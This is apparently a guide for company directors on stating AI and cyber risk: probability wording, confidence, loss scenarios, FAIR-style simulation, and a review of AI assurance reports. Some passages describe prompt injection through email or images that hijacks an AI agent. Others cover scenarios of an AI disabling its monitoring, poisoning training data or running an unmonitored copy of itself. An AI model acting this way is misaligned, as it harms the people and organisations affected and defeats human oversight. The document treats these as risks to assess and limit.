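A 15% chance of a data leak is "very unlikely" on the US scale but only "unlikely" on the other three. If a board's security adviser once worked in intelligence and its supplier uses the IPCC's scale, they could describe the same estimate differently or use the same word for different estimates.

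Scales that assign numbers to probability words work better when they follow ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from the numbers people already attach to each word, and readers understood them better than the official ones. But the improvement was limited. Budescu reports that about 40% of readers' estimates agreed with the new climate scale, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

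A verbal likelihood scale, like the bands of a heat map, can hide large differences, especially between very rare harms. The IPCC's lowest label covers both a one-in-200 chance and a one-in-a-million chance. A board needs to know which of the two it is accepting when the harm could kill thousands of people.

### Words, ranges, percentages and frequencies

Writers tend to prefer expressing likelihood in words, while readers tend to prefer numbers, which Teigen describes as a paradox. Words feel natural and don't imply false precision, but they can also influence a decision. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told it had "some possibility" of working as when told its success was "quite uncertain", even though another group had given the two phrases the same probabilities. A manager who wants approval for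 a launch could easily choose the more hopeful phrase without noticing.

Some phrases carry almost no information about likelihood. Teigen cites research in which people translated "not certain" into probabilities from 5% to 70%, and lists "it cannot be ruled out" and "risk remains" among phrases too vague to be useful. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, the phrase had a practical meaning because it triggered stronger safeguards. If a board paper uses the phrase without linking it to a specific response, directors can't tell whether it means a 1% or a 40% chance.

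The best-supported way to state likelihood is a word with its range in brackets, such as "likely (60–80%)", which helped readers in all the experiments on the climate and intelligence scales. Writers can use a narrower range than the scale's default when the evidence is good. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw narrower ranges gave narrower estimates.

A percentage is clear and easy to combine with financial figures, but by itself it doesn't show what it is a percentage of. A writer who uses a frequency such as "3 in 100" is more likely to say what the 100 are. The format also affects people's judgements. Ebert and colleagues found that people who estimated the chance of an avalanche as a frequency gave lower estimates than people who used percentages, both for "likely" and for the lowest danger level. These people were producing estimates, not reading them, so the study doesn't show which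 format directors would understand better.

A sensible approach is to give the percentage and then restate it as a number of people or events. A paper that compares frequencies should use the same total throughout, because "3 in 1,000" and "1 in 200" are hard to compare at a glance.

### Saying what the rate counts

To interpret a rate, readers need to know its *denominator*, the total from which the cases come. For example, "The assistant reveals personal data 0.1% of the time" could refer to 0.1% of conversations or 0.1% of deliberate attacks. If customers have 5,000 conversations a day, the first would mean about five leaks a day. If the company sees 1,000 attacks a year, the second would mean about one leak a year.

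An estimate of future likelihood also needs a time period. A 10% chance of a serious breach could refer to one year or to all five years of a contract. A 10% chance each year is about a 41% chance over the five years, if the years are independent.

Even then, directors may disagree about what counts as a "serious breach". Budescu and colleagues recommend defining the event as precisely as possible, so that readers don't confuse doubt about its meaning with doubt about whether it will happen. For example, a report could replace "serious breach" with "an outsider obtains the records of more than 1,000 customers".

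A relative change, such as "doubled" or "fell by half", means little without the rates before and after. Suppose an update doubles the rate at which a hospital's AI system suggests a dangerous dose, and the system makes 100,000 suggestions a year. If the rate rose from one in a million to two in a million, the hospital should expect one extra dangerous suggestion every ten years. If it rose from 1% to 2%, the hospital should expect 1,000 extra every year.

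Percentages of percentages cause a similar problem. The cybersecurity experts thought AI would raise a criminal group's chance of success from 25% to as much as 35%, which is a rise of up to 10 percentage points, or 40% of the original chance. "AI makes attackers up to 40% more likely to succeed" would be accurate, but a hurried reader could think attackers now succeed 40% of the time.

### Likelihood and confidence

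*Likelihood* is how probable an event is, and *confidence* is how good the evidence for that estimate is. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) gives the example of an analyst who puts a candidate's chance of winning an election at 50%. The analyst may have done a rigorous study and found the race even, or may know nothing about either candidate. The likelihood is 50% in both cases, but only the first estimate rests on evidence.

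Low confidence can change a decision even when the likelihood is high. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden had little doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but he could offer this judgement only with low confidence because analysts had found no other parts of the programme. Bush decided not to attack because his policy required an imminent threat and the evidence was too weak to show one.

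Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts, each of which answers a different question for a board:

- **Reliability of the evidence:** does the estimate come from tests of this system, or mostly from what people already believed?
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how far apart are the estimates of well-informed people?
- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much could further work change the estimate, and how soon?

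In their experiment, national security professionals considered all three when evaluating decisions. The last is especially useful to directors considering a delay. If two weeks of testing could move an estimate from 10% to either 1% or 40%, waiting may be worthwhile. If a year of testing would hardly move it, the board may as well decide now.

Boards have reason to care whether a 10% chance comes from thorough testing or a rough guess, because they can often pay for more evidence before deciding and may later have to justify a harmful decision to customers, regulators or a court. Classical decision theory holds that both estimates should count the same, which is reasonable if the board must choose immediately and cares only about average results.

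A US government climate report, quoted in *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning*, gives both in one sentence. It calls more frequent and intense extreme heat "virtually certain" as the world warms and adds "high confidence" in brackets. A board paper should also give the reason for its confidence, because "high" and "low" are as open to interpretation as "likely". It should keep this judgement apart from statistical phrases such as "95% confidence", which describe how a calculation works and don't cover weaknesses in the test. The retailer could write:

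> Without the $50 limit, we would expect about 240 fraudulent refunds a year, but there could be as few as 24 or as many as 2,400. We have low confidence in this estimate because it depends mostly on our fraud team's guess at how many people would try. Asking other retailers would take two weeks and could narrow the range a lot, while more red-teaming would barely change it.

The reason should appear next to the estimate, because summaries tend to drop caveats. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2019) describes the British government's published 2002 case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The original intelligence assessments had included warnings about the evidence. A later inquiry found no deliberate distortion, but it found that the published version had left out these warnings or not made them clear enough.

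### Unknowns that no range covers

A range doesn't account for anything missing from the threat model behind it. The retailer's range of 24 to 2,400 refunds counts only those obtained with forged authorisations, not any that an attacker might get by hiding instructions in a photo of a damaged product. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that a list of possible explanations may need a "none of the above" category, and that it is hard to give this category a probability.

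If staff widened the range to allow for unknown attacks, say to 5,000 refunds, directors would wrongly take the higher figure to mean more of the same fraud. They might then pay for a safeguard that detects forged notes but does nothing about photos.

It is better to describe the gap separately. The paper can name each attack that the testers know about but haven't tried, and give the time needed to test it. For attacks nobody has thought of, it can recommend measures that limit the damage whatever the cause. The retailer could, for example, cap total refunds at $2,000 a day and have the system alert staff when refunds rise well above normal. Even without knowing how an attacker would take the money, directors can judge whether they could tolerate losing $2,000 in a day.

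Sometimes the evidence doesn't support an estimate. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, lists "inconclusive" as one of eight ways to express the result of an assessment, alongside approximate probabilities and descriptions of where the uncertainty comes from. Testers should also be able to report a result as inconclusive. If a company's template offers only "low", "medium" and "high", they may record an inconclusive result as "low" just because they found nothing.

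### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Managers may worry that a range will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others saw no range but read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

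The vague caveat did more harm than the range. The table shows the combined results of the four experiments as fractions of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| What readers saw besides the figure | Change in trust in the figure | Change in trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (no clear effect) |
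| A vague verbal caveat | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The researchers then ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the 3.9% unemployment rate made the figure seem less certain but had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

In one experiment, a range reduced trust in the figure only when it appeared without a main estimate. The word "estimated" had no effect on trust, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. In another experiment, people did not find the widest range any more uncertain than the narrowest, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. A board paper should therefore say whether a range is wide enough to affect the decision.

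A small loss of trust in an uncertain figure may be appropriate, since readers should rely on it less. But the 2020 experiments concerned facts about the present, and much of what a board reads about risk concerns the future. They also didn't test statements about the quality of the evidence, such as "our confidence is low". *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists when a forecast of COVID-19 deaths was given as a range instead of a single number. The 2020 experiments are good evidence for replacing vague caveats with ranges, but they don't show that stating the uncertainty in a forecast leaves trust unchanged.

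### When directors want one number

A director with 12 papers to read may reasonably ask for one number, and the paper can provide it as long as the range follows. Suppose the retailer's directors will accept up to $400,000 a year in refund fraud. The main estimate, $120,000, is well within that limit, but the top of the range, $1.2m, is three times as high as the limit. A director who saw only the main estimate would think the risk was acceptable. If the whole range were below $400,000, giving the main estimate alone would do little harm, and the paper could say that the decision is the same anywhere in the range.

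People who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who read them as words, and more willing to gather further information. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports these results from experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. The experiments tested some analysts' worry that any number will make a guess look scientific and encourage people to take risks.

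The researchers also found, however, that using numbers made people who had to produce the estimates themselves more overconfident, especially those whose judgement was already poor. A company that asks its testers for probabilities should therefore train them and later compare their estimates with what happened. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that, in a study of 1,894 national security officials, just two minutes of training significantly improved performance.

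Staff may at first resist putting numbers beside probability words. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that did this from 2004 to 2011. Its members initially objected that the numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to them and began to pay more attention to their own judgements.

### How far this evidence applies to directors

None of these experiments tested company directors. The participants most like directors were the national security professionals, who also weigh incomplete evidence before serious decisions. Their results support giving senior readers numbers and a separate statement of confidence. But they responded to survey scenarios, without the pressure a board can face from a launch date, the share price or the chief executive.

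Directors probably differ in how they read probability words, since students, the public and avalanche professionals all did. How much they differ is less certain, because in the experiment on the intelligence scale, people who were better with numbers followed the official meanings more closely, and directors may be better with numbers than the average participant.

The results on trust are harder to apply to boards. A newspaper reader who doubts an unemployment figure can do little about it, but a director can question the manager who wrote the paper and will see that manager again next quarter. This could make honesty about uncertainty more valuable, or make managers more afraid of it. Hart and colleagues call for research that involves decision-makers because their conclusions may depend on how uncertainty is presented.

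Before a paper goes out, its author can test the wording by asking three colleagues from other departments to write down the event, probability and time period they think it describes. If their answers differ, directors' answers probably will too.

### Rewriting weak sentences

The figures in these examples are invented.

| Weak sentence | Rewrite | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals are likely to try this attack. | Criminals are likely (60–80%) to try this attack within three months of launch. | Readers disagree about "likely", and a range in a glossary would go unread. |
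| The assistant leaks data 0.1% of the time. | The assistant revealed another customer's data in 1 of every 1,000 conversations we checked. At 5,000 conversations a day, that means about five leaks a day. | The rate now has a denominator, and directors can see what it means in practice. |
| There is a 10% chance of a serious breach. | We estimate a 10% chance (range 3–25%) that an outsider will obtain more than 1,000 customers' records through the assistant in the next 12 months. | Directors could have disagreed about both the event and the period. |
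| The new filter halves successful attacks. | With the new filter, 20 in 100 attempts succeeded, down from 40 in 100 with the same attacks. | Halving could also have meant a fall from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. |
| There is some uncertainty about the cost of fraud. | We expect fraud to cost about $120,000 a year, but it could cost anywhere from $12,000 to $1.2m. We don't know how many people will try. | A vague caveat costs more trust than a range and tells directors less. |
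| We are highly confident that the agent is safe. | We think the agent is very unlikely (under 1%) to delete a customer's files in its first year. Our confidence is only moderate, because we tested it on a copy of the system and not on the live one. | The original mixed up the likelihood of harm with the quality of the evidence, and didn't say what "safe" meant. |
| Other attacks cannot be ruled out. | We have not tested attacks hidden in images. A test would take two weeks, and we recommend turning off image uploads until then. | Directors can act on a named gap. |

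## From a technical failure to consequences for people and the organisation

Directors can understand that an attack has a 5% chance of working and still not know what would happen if it did. A hijacked AI agent might send one embarrassing email or every patient's medical file, depending on what it can reach and how soon somebody notices. A *loss scenario* traces one chain of events from a technical failure to a harm, with estimates of how often it would happen and how much damage it would do.

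### Building a loss scenario

IT Magazine's *Putting Numbers on Cyber Risk* gives a test for entries on a company's list of risks. Each must name a threat, an asset, an effect and a period of time. "Cloud" fails, and so does "weak passwords", which describes only a poor defence. "Prompt injection" would also fail, because it names a method of attack but not what the attacker gets.

Suppose a chain of private clinics with 200,000 patients has an AI agent that reads incoming email and books appointments. Testers have hijacked it with instructions hidden in an email. The clinics' scenario for the next 12 months, with invented details, might be:

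| Part of the scenario | The clinics' answer |
|---|---|
| Failure | The agent obeys instructions hidden in an email |
| Trigger | A criminal who wants medical records for blackmail sends the email |
| Permissions | The agent can open every patient's file and send email to anyone without approval |
| People harmed | Patients whose diagnoses the criminal can read, and patients who miss treatment while the booking system is off |
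| How staff notice | An alert about unusual outgoing email or, if that fails, a ransom demand weeks later |
| Costs | Investigators, letters to patients, legal claims, fines and patients who go elsewhere |

The agent's permissions and the time taken to detect the hijack largely determine the size of the loss, but neither affects the attack success rate. If the agent could open only the files of patients with an appointment that week, the same hijack would expose a few thousand people at most. The scenario therefore shows that restricting the agent's permissions would limit the loss, which the test result alone would not show.

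Vague scenarios produce estimates that nobody can compare. In the pilot using Cybench tasks to estimate malware risk, Murray and colleagues found that experts kept asking for details of the scenario. Two groups of experts also drew different conclusions from the same test evidence, although the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The clinics should settle in advance whether "a leak" means one file or a thousand, and whether it counts if staff recall the email before anyone opens it.

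### Frequency and size of loss

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is one of the most established methods for putting numbers on such a scenario. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". The frequency has two inputs:

loss events per year = threat events per year × susceptibility

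A *threat event* is an action that could cause a loss, such as a criminal's attempt to hijack the agent. *Susceptibility* is the chance that a threat event becomes a loss event. If the clinics expect four serious attempts a year and each has a 5% chance of success, they should expect 0.2 leaks a year, or one every five years.

Red-team results are evidence about susceptibility, provided they measure success per threat event. If a threat event means a criminal's whole campaign of 50 emails, the success rate for one email understates susceptibility. FAIR also lets analysts break susceptibility down by comparing the attacker's skill with the strength of the defences, each as a percentile. The FAIR Institute does not require this step, and a company with good test results can skip it.

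The size of the loss also has two parts. *Primary loss* comes directly from the event, such as the cost of investigators. *Secondary loss* comes from other people's reactions, such as a fine or a lawsuit, and only some events cause it. FAIR sorts both into six forms: lost productivity, the cost of responding, the cost of replacing assets, fines and judgments, damage to reputation, and loss of competitive advantage.

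### Expert ranges and simulation

Analysts ask experts for ranges because nobody knows that there will be exactly four attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adopts a procedure called IDEA to reduce overconfidence. Each expert gives a lowest, highest and best estimate, and then says how sure they are that the range contains the true value. Published records and the company's own data can narrow the ranges. In IT Magazine's illustration, experts alone might put a loss between 100,000 and 50 million Swiss francs, and data from the same industry might narrow this to between 400,000 and 5 million.

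Asking an AI model for the estimates would be quicker, but when Murray and colleagues tried this in their 2025 study of nine kinds of cyberattack, the models gave narrower ranges than human experts and a lower total risk. In some scenarios, the narrow ranges lowered the average so much that parts of the risk seemed to shrink when criminals used AI. Newer models may do better, but a company should check a model's ranges against people's before relying on them.

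A *Monte Carlo simulation* combines the ranges. For each simulated year, a computer draws a number of attempts and a susceptibility from their ranges, works out how many leaks occur, draws a cost for each and adds up the costs. After thousands of simulated years, the share in which losses exceeded $5m is the estimated yearly chance of losing more than $5m. Plotting this chance for every amount produces a *loss exceedance curve*, which slopes downwards because losses are less likely to exceed larger amounts.

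The simulation can also correct the common error of estimating the average by multiplying the most likely values. Suppose the clinics expect two to eight attempts a year, most likely four, and a susceptibility of 2.5% to 10%, most likely 5%. Multiplying the most likely values gives 0.2 leaks a year. If the probability rises in a straight line to the most likely value and falls in a straight line after it, the average is about 0.27. It is higher because both ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it.

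### A worked example

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the clinics settle on 0.2 leaks a year. If leaks happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is:

1 − e^(−leaks per year × years)

The chance of at least one leak is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%, in one year and 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%, in three years, where *e* is about 2.718. A director who hears "once every five years" might not expect nearly even odds of a leak during a three-year contract.

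The analyst then estimates how much leaks of different sizes would cost:

| What happens | Share of leaks | Cost of each | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alert stops the leak after a few files | 60% | $0.2m | $0.12m |
| Hundreds of files leave, and some patients claim compensation | 20% | $0.9m | $0.18m |
| Thousands of files leave, and a regulator fines the company | 10% | $4m | $0.40m |
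| Most files leave, and patients sue | 8% | $6m | $0.48m |
| The criminal publishes the files, and many patients go elsewhere | 2% | $16m | $0.32m |

The mean cost of a leak is $1.5m, so the expected loss is 0.2 × $1.5m, or $0.3m a year. To get points on the curve, the analyst multiplies 0.2 by the share of leaks above each amount and applies the formula again:

| Cost of a leak | Share of leaks that cost more | Such leaks per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
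|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 0.2 | 18% |
| $0.5m | 40% | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| $1m | 20% | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| $5m | 10% | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| $10m | 2% | 0.004 | 0.4% |

A full simulation would also count years in which several smaller leaks add up. Counting them raises the chance of losing more than $1m from 3.9% to about 4.4% and barely changes the chance of losing more than $5m.

The clinics are unlikely to lose close to the $0.3m average in any given year. In about 82% of years they would lose nothing, but in a bad year they could lose $6m or $16m. A petty fraud that cost $0.3m every year would have the same average, but the company could budget for it. The most expensive tenth of leaks accounts for more than half of the expected loss from leaks.

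Directors who compare safeguards by average loss can also choose the wrong one. Suppose the clinics can afford either a filter that stops half of the successful hijacks or a limit on the files the agent can open, which would keep the cost of any leak to $4m. The filter reduces the expected loss to $0.15m, compared with $0.22m for the limit. But the filter leaves a 1% yearly chance of a leak that costs more than $5m, which the limit removes. If a $5m loss would close several clinics, directors may well prefer the limit.

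All these figures depend on the estimate of 0.2 leaks a year. The clinics' ranges imply that the rate could be as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.8, which would make the yearly chance of a leak costing more than $5m 0.5% or 7.7% respectively. The formula also assumes that one leak does not change the chance of another. In practice, criminals may repeat an attack that worked, or the company may fix the flaw after the first leak.

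### Whether the estimates are accurate

Researchers have seldom checked such forecasts against what later happened. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) expresses moderate confidence that threat modelling and probabilistic analysis help companies organise their thinking about risk, but it advises caution, partly because validation against real incidents is limited. It also warns against having the same experts supply a model's numbers and validate the model.

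Insurers have far more data than a single company, but their models still produce widely different loss estimates. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high* (2023) describes how the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared three commercial models using 1.8 million policies. For a once-in-50-years cyber disaster, the highest loss estimate was about five times the lowest. For a once-in-200-years disaster, Singh (2024) reports estimates from $15.6bn to $33.4bn. According to Carrier Management (2023), the broker also found that the models were gradually converging as better data became available. Even models that converge could all be wrong, especially about disasters that have never happened.

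Regulators once let some banks use their own models to work out how much capital to hold against operational losses such as fraud and system failures. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) concluded that this approach was too complex, and that banks' methods differed so much that the results were hard to compare and had eroded confidence in capital ratios. The committee replaced the banks' models with a standard formula. According to *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, banks still planned to use their models for a separate capital calculation that looks at future risks. A board has an easier task than a banking regulator because it mostly needs to compare risks within one company, where staff can use the same method for all of them.

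Some evidence suggests that cyber incidents are predictable. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) cites studies that predict them from a company's publicly visible characteristics, although these studies don't show which systems create the risk. It is harder to predict how much a safeguard will help. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, show that simple statistics can make companies that spend more on security look more likely to suffer a breach. Once researchers account for the threats a company faces and how exposed it is, security is important in explaining who gets breached.

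### Whether they improve decisions

Surveys of companies that have adopted cyber risk quantification show more satisfaction than proven results. Gartner (2023) found that 62% of adopters reported soft gains, such as credibility and awareness of risk, but only 36% reported that it had reduced risk, saved money or influenced a decision. In a separate survey, Gartner's *Cyber Risk Quantification (CRQ)*, 97% of 208 leaders at companies using quantification reported benefits, and 52% said it had given leadership more confidence in the security team. That confidence is only a benefit if the team deserves it, which neither survey measured.

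Many of these companies may not be using the method as described here. IT Magazine cites a 2024 Gartner survey of 155 security and risk leaders, in which only 20% of self-described adopters had reached statistical modelling. Most of the rest still used rating scales or single figures. So neither the disappointing results nor the good ones show whether simulation works.

*Where Are We On Cyber?* (Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse, 2025) draws on 2021 interviews with 18 executives, directors, security chiefs and consultants from large UK organisations. Most said the board's only real decision on cybersecurity was the size of the budget, and the researchers found that boards had little way of verifying the risk themselves. A money figure would help directors set the budget, but it could also encourage them to think about nothing else. Opdenbusch and colleagues suggest that boards should also decide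 matters such as the longest outage the company can tolerate. The clinics' directors could decide whether an AI agent should be able to send medical files outside the company at all.

### The dispute over money figures

Stating a cyber risk in money lets directors compare it with everything else the company could spend on. NACD's handbook recommends that boards ask for the main risks as likelihoods and financial losses, and set their risk appetite in financial terms. IT Magazine gives the example of a Swiss manufacturer that had switched off two-factor login for its customers because they found it annoying. For years, the risk of criminals taking over accounts had been one of many rated "high". Analysts then estimated that two-factor login would reduce the expected yearly loss from about 7 million francs to 2.5 million, at a cost of 200,000.

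Even if the analysts had overestimated the saving tenfold, it would still have been more than twice the cost. A money figure is most useful when, as here, the decision doesn't depend on its being exact. The figure still has to be complete, though, and the article doesn't say whether the 200,000 francs included sales lost to annoyed customers, which were the reason the company had switched the feature off.

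The main objection is that the data are limited. In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues explain that companies have considered their loss data too sensitive to share, and propose cryptographic methods for pooling it without revealing it. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* points out that policymakers still can't say how much harm cyber incidents cause or whether the situation is improving. Murray and colleagues add that criminals seldom reveal their failed attacks, which makes success rates hard to estimate, and that data more than a year old may be out of date. A recently installed AI agent also has almost no history of its own.

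Another objection is false precision. A simulation can produce an expected loss of $312,450 when its most important input was one manager's guess. Rounding helps, but directors also need a *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how much the result changes when each uncertain input changes. For the clinics, it would show that doubling the number of attempts doubles the expected loss. In the trade magazine article *Modelling cyber risk*, FAIR's detractors call its results guesswork. They are partly right, but a board that rejects the estimate still has to decide, and will then rely on guesses that nobody has written down.

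Some of the advice comes from people with an interest in the method. The president of SAFE Security, who founded the FAIR Institute, wrote the metrics section in NACD's handbook with two others. A member of one of the institute's committees wrote the IT Magazine article. FAIR Institute's *Gartner’s New CRQ Report Signals a Major Milestone* calls the debate over whether to quantify cyber risk "largely settled", which is hard to reconcile with how few forecasts anyone has checked. These interests don't make the advice wrong, but a board should find out whether anyone independent has validated the model before it relies on the results. NACD includes that question in its own list for management.

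### Harm to people outside the company

In FAIR, harm to outsiders counts as a loss only when it costs the company money. Suppose a recruitment firm's AI system wrongly rejects 400 disabled applicants. Two of them find out and sue, and the firm pays each $50,000. The loss is $100,000, and the harm to the other 398 adds nothing to it. If the system's reasons were harder to discover and nobody sued, the calculated loss would fall to zero, though the applicants would suffer the same harm.

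*Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) criticises FAIR for including people's values and relationships only as far as somebody can translate them into money. The FAIR Institute says the model can also measure risk in non-financial terms. An analyst could calculate frequency the same way and count injured patients instead of dollars. Lawfare's list of harms that cyber policy should measure includes deaths, injuries and stolen information as well as financial loss.

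Governments put a money value on preventing a death when they decide, for example, whether a road barrier is worth its cost. A company could use such values to choose between two safeguards for patients. But it should not add them to its own expected losses, because directors could no longer tell how much of the total the company would pay and how much was harm to other people.

A board report should therefore have a separate line for harm to others, giving the number of people, what would happen to them and whether anyone could put it right. A low cost to the company should not lower the priority of a risk on that line. For example, if the clinics' insurer agreed to pay for any leak above $1m, the company's risk would fall sharply, but a criminal would still have the patients' diagnoses.

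Loss of rights is harder to count than injury, because people may not know it has happened. The recruitment firm could review a random sample of rejected applications to estimate the total. It can't rely on complaints, since only two of the 400 applicants complained.

### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

For a developer of frontier models, the worst scenarios include terrorists using a model to make a biological weapon, and *loss of control*, in which a powerful AI system acts against people's intentions and they can't stop it. The company's own loss is a very poor measure of such harms, because shareholders can lose no more than their investment, even if the damage to the world is a thousand times larger.

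Estimates of harm to the world pose a different problem because they can vary so widely. If experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe between one in 10 million and one in 10,000, and the deaths it would cause between 1,000 and 10 million, the expected number of deaths a year could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 1,000. An average from that range would give directors almost no useful information. Murray and colleagues explain that for a kind of attack that doesn't yet happen, the starting number of attackers is zero, so there is no past rate to adjust for the effect of AI.

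A *reasonable worst-case scenario* describes the most severe version of an event that well-informed people still consider plausible. To write one, staff can start with an ordinary version and make it worse one assumption at a time: the attacker is skilled, the main safeguard fails, nobody notices for months. They stop when a further step would need a coincidence that the experts don't find believable, and they record where they stopped and who disagreed. A developer's scenario might be:

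> A small group with some training in biology gets past our safeguards. Over several months it uses the model to solve problems that would otherwise have stopped it, then releases a pathogen that kills thousands of people. Its questions look like ordinary research, so we learn of its plans only after the release. We can't give a defensible probability for this scenario. It depends on our filter missing the group's requests, and outside testers got past that filter twice in three weeks.

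The last sentence gives directors something to act on, since they can refuse to release the model until testers have spent another three weeks attacking an improved filter. But a vivid scenario can make one danger seem more likely than others that nobody has described, and directors may mistake it for a forecast or for the worst possible outcome. The paper should say that it is neither, and should include a different kind of scenario, such as an AI agent disabling the software that monitors it.

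Without a probability, directors can't compare the risk with an expected loss, so they need to set limits in advance. Murray and colleagues criticise the capability thresholds that AI companies use for this purpose. Because a threshold doesn't measure risk, a company can't tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether it is enough. Murray and colleagues would like regulators to set limits on expected harm instead. Such limits would be better once the estimates are reliable enough to use. Until then, a limit should concern something staff can observe, such as "no release if outside testers can get usable weapons instructions" or "no agent may change its own monitoring software".

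This kind of limit can be too strict or too loose, and nobody can calculate which. But like a capability threshold, it is in place before anyone is under pressure to meet a launch date.

### Choosing between money, people and a described scenario

Whether to quantify a harm or describe it as a scenario depends on who bears it and whether anyone can defend an estimate of its frequency. One way to test an estimate is to ask two informed people to estimate the frequency separately. If the board would make the same decision on either estimate, the number is good enough to use. If the estimates would lead to opposite decisions and no practical amount of further work could bring them closer, the board paper should describe the scenario and state the disagreement.

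| Use | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Money, as a range and a chance of exceeding a stated loss | The company bears the loss or can fully compensate others, and it has usable data on frequency and cost | Refund fraud |
| The number of people affected and what happens to them | Others suffer harm that money would not undo, and staff can estimate how many | Dangerous doses; unfair rejections |
| A described scenario and a limit, without a probability | The harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, and nobody can defend a frequency | Help with a biological weapon; loss of control |

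Many scenarios need more than one of these. The clinics could report theirs like this:

> We estimate a 2% chance (range 0.5–8%) of a leak that costs the company more than $5m in the next 12 months. In a leak of that size, a criminal would obtain the medical files of more than 100,000 patients. We could pay them compensation, but we could not make their files private again. We propose limiting the agent to the files of patients with an appointment that week. If it can't work within that limit, we will switch it off.

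## What published AI assurance reports do well and badly

The clinics' managers can test how their own AI agent handles email, but for evidence about the model inside it they mostly have to rely on what others have published. An *assurance report*, written by the developer or by someone outside the company, gives evidence that an AI system is acceptably safe or secure. Directors of a company that buys AI may see one in place of test results, and a developer's staff may base a board paper on one. The main reports of 2026 contain a lot of careful evidence, but a director who reads only the summaries often can't tell how strong that evidence is or what decision should follow.

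### Who writes the reports and what they can see

| Kind of report | What it covers | Author | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One new model: what it can do and how it behaved in tests | The developer | Full |
| Risk report | The overall risk from the developer's models, with safeguards in place | The developer | Full |
| Outside evaluator's report | A particular question about a model or company | A non-profit or a testing company | Anything from public documents to internal records |
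| Government institute's assessment | Usually dangerous abilities, such as hacking | A public body | The model itself, if the developer agrees |

At least one report of each kind covers the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, which makes the four kinds easy to compare. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Largely because it was so good at hacking, the company offered it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Anthropic now has newer versions, such as the one *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes, so the findings on Mythos Preview matter here mainly as examples of reporting.

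A risk report can also cover models that customers never see. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report Anthropic published in August 2026 discusses two internal models, including one that only its staff will use. A system card published at launch would not cover any harm these models could do inside the company.

### A risk rated "very low"

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is a 60-page report on the risk that its model Mythos Preview could, without being asked, tamper with the company's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. Anthropic's staff use the model heavily for coding and other technical work. The report doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

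The first few pages of Anthropic's report suit a director well. They list four main findings, then summarise the threat, the safeguards and the overall rating in a one-page table. Anthropic also discloses errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors were dangerous with this model, but wrote that the same standard of work would not be good enough for a more capable one.

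Anthropic considers Mythos Preview both its best-behaved model and its riskiest, which may puzzle directors. The model is more capable than earlier ones and works with less supervision, so its rare bad actions could do more damage. Anthropic's documents compare it to a seasoned mountain guide, who can take clients on more dangerous climbs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects that climbers choose their risks, whereas the public is more like the passengers on a plane with AI as its engine. A board should take the objection seriously, because most of the people a disaster would harm have no say in the decision.

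One example Anthropic gives, in a footnote, of the harm it has in mind is raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. But Anthropic doesn't put a number on "very low", so directors can't tell how small a chance of this harm they would be accepting. Anthropic may be right not to give a figure that nobody could defend, but directors then need some other way to tell when the risk has become too high.

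To support the rating, Anthropic assesses how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to get past the company's monitoring and security. It makes both assessments for six routes to harm, such as planting a weakness in code or poisoning the data that will train later models, and grades the strength of each factor that reduces the risk. For the route in which the model keeps an unmonitored copy of itself running on Anthropic's computers, it grades three factors as weak and one as moderate. A director can't tell from these grades how the factors add up to a very low risk.

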